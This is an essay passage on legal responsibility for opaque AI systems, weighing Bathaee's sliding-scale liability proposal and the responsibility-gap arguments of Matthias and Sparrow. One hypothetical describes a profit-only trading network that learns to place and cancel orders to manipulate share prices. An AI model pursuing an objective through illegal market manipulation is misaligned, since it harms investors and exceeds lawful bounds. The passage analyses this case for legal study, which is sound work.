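The man with the insulin pump doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but much of the law depends on what somebody intended or could have foreseen. The lawyer Yavar Bathaee argued in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) that tests of intent and foreseeability fail when a system's own developers don't understand it.

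Suppose an investment fund trains a network to trade shares, with profit as the only objective. The network learns to place large orders and cancel them moments later, which moves the price in the fund's favour. American law forbids traders to place orders that they intend to cancel. A prosecutor could look for a human trader's intent in messages or colleagues' testimony, but for the network there are only its weights and a record of trades. Its developers intended to make a profit, which is legal, and they may not have known about the cancelled orders.

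Investors who lost money could sue the fund for negligence instead, but courts generally limit liability for negligence to harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. The fund might argue that nobody could have predicted what the network would learn.

Bathaee distinguished between strong black boxes, about which people can find out nothing useful, and weak ones, for which they can at least roughly rank the inputs by importance. He opposed strict liability for AI in general, as well as detailed transparency rules, because he thought both would discourage innovation and keep small companies out. Under the sliding scale he proposed, courts would apply the usual tests of intent and causation if a system is transparent or a person supervises it closely. The more opaque and independent the system, the less a claimant would have to prove, so a company could be liable just for testing or deploying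 it carelessly.

He is right about offences that depend on intent, but foreseeability is less of an obstacle than he suggests. Courts usually ask whether someone could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not exactly how it came about. A fund that rewards a network only for profit can foresee that it might learn to manipulate prices, especially once other networks have done so. The fund can also compare the prices that followed the cancelled orders with those at other times, or run the network in a simulated market. In this respect a network is easier to investigate than a trader, because the fund can test it many times under the same conditions.

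Philosophers had already raised a similar problem about blame. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator of a machine that keeps learning can predict or fully control what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody can justly be blamed for what they do.

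A common reply is that somebody chose to use the machine. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but people blame him because he decided to drive after drinking. Likewise, a company that puts a network in charge of insulin doses knows that it doesn't understand the network, and it can be held responsible for taking that risk. The CFPB's circular applied similar reasoning to lenders.

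Robert Sparrow anticipated this reply in *Killer Robots* (2007), which is about autonomous weapons. An army could decide that the officer who sends such a weapon into battle accepts responsibility for whatever it does. Sparrow thought this would be unfair to the officer, since the officer can't control which targets the weapon chooses.

The reply is strongest when using the system was a bad decision. If a hospital installs a diagnostic network without testing it on its own patients, and the network misses a tumour, the hospital is to blame in much the same way as the driver. But suppose the hospital tested the network carefully, found that it missed half as many tumours as the radiologists did, and kept checking its results. The network will still miss some tumours. A patient whose tumour it missed has been harmed, but it is hard to say what the hospital should have done differently.

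In that case there may be nobody to blame, as Matthias feared, though the same is true when a careful doctor prescribes a well-tested drug and the patient has a rare reaction. The patient might still get compensation, because a court can make a manufacturer or an insurer pay without finding anyone at fault. But nobody deserves punishment for her injury, and a criminal court can't convict the trading fund of a crime that requires intent if nobody intended the result.

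To find out which kind of case it is, a court needs to know what tests the hospital ran, what the results were, who read them and whether anyone objected. It doesn't need to understand the network. Those facts are in reports and emails that a judge can read, so the hospital can hide them only by withholding the documents, which a court can order it to hand over.
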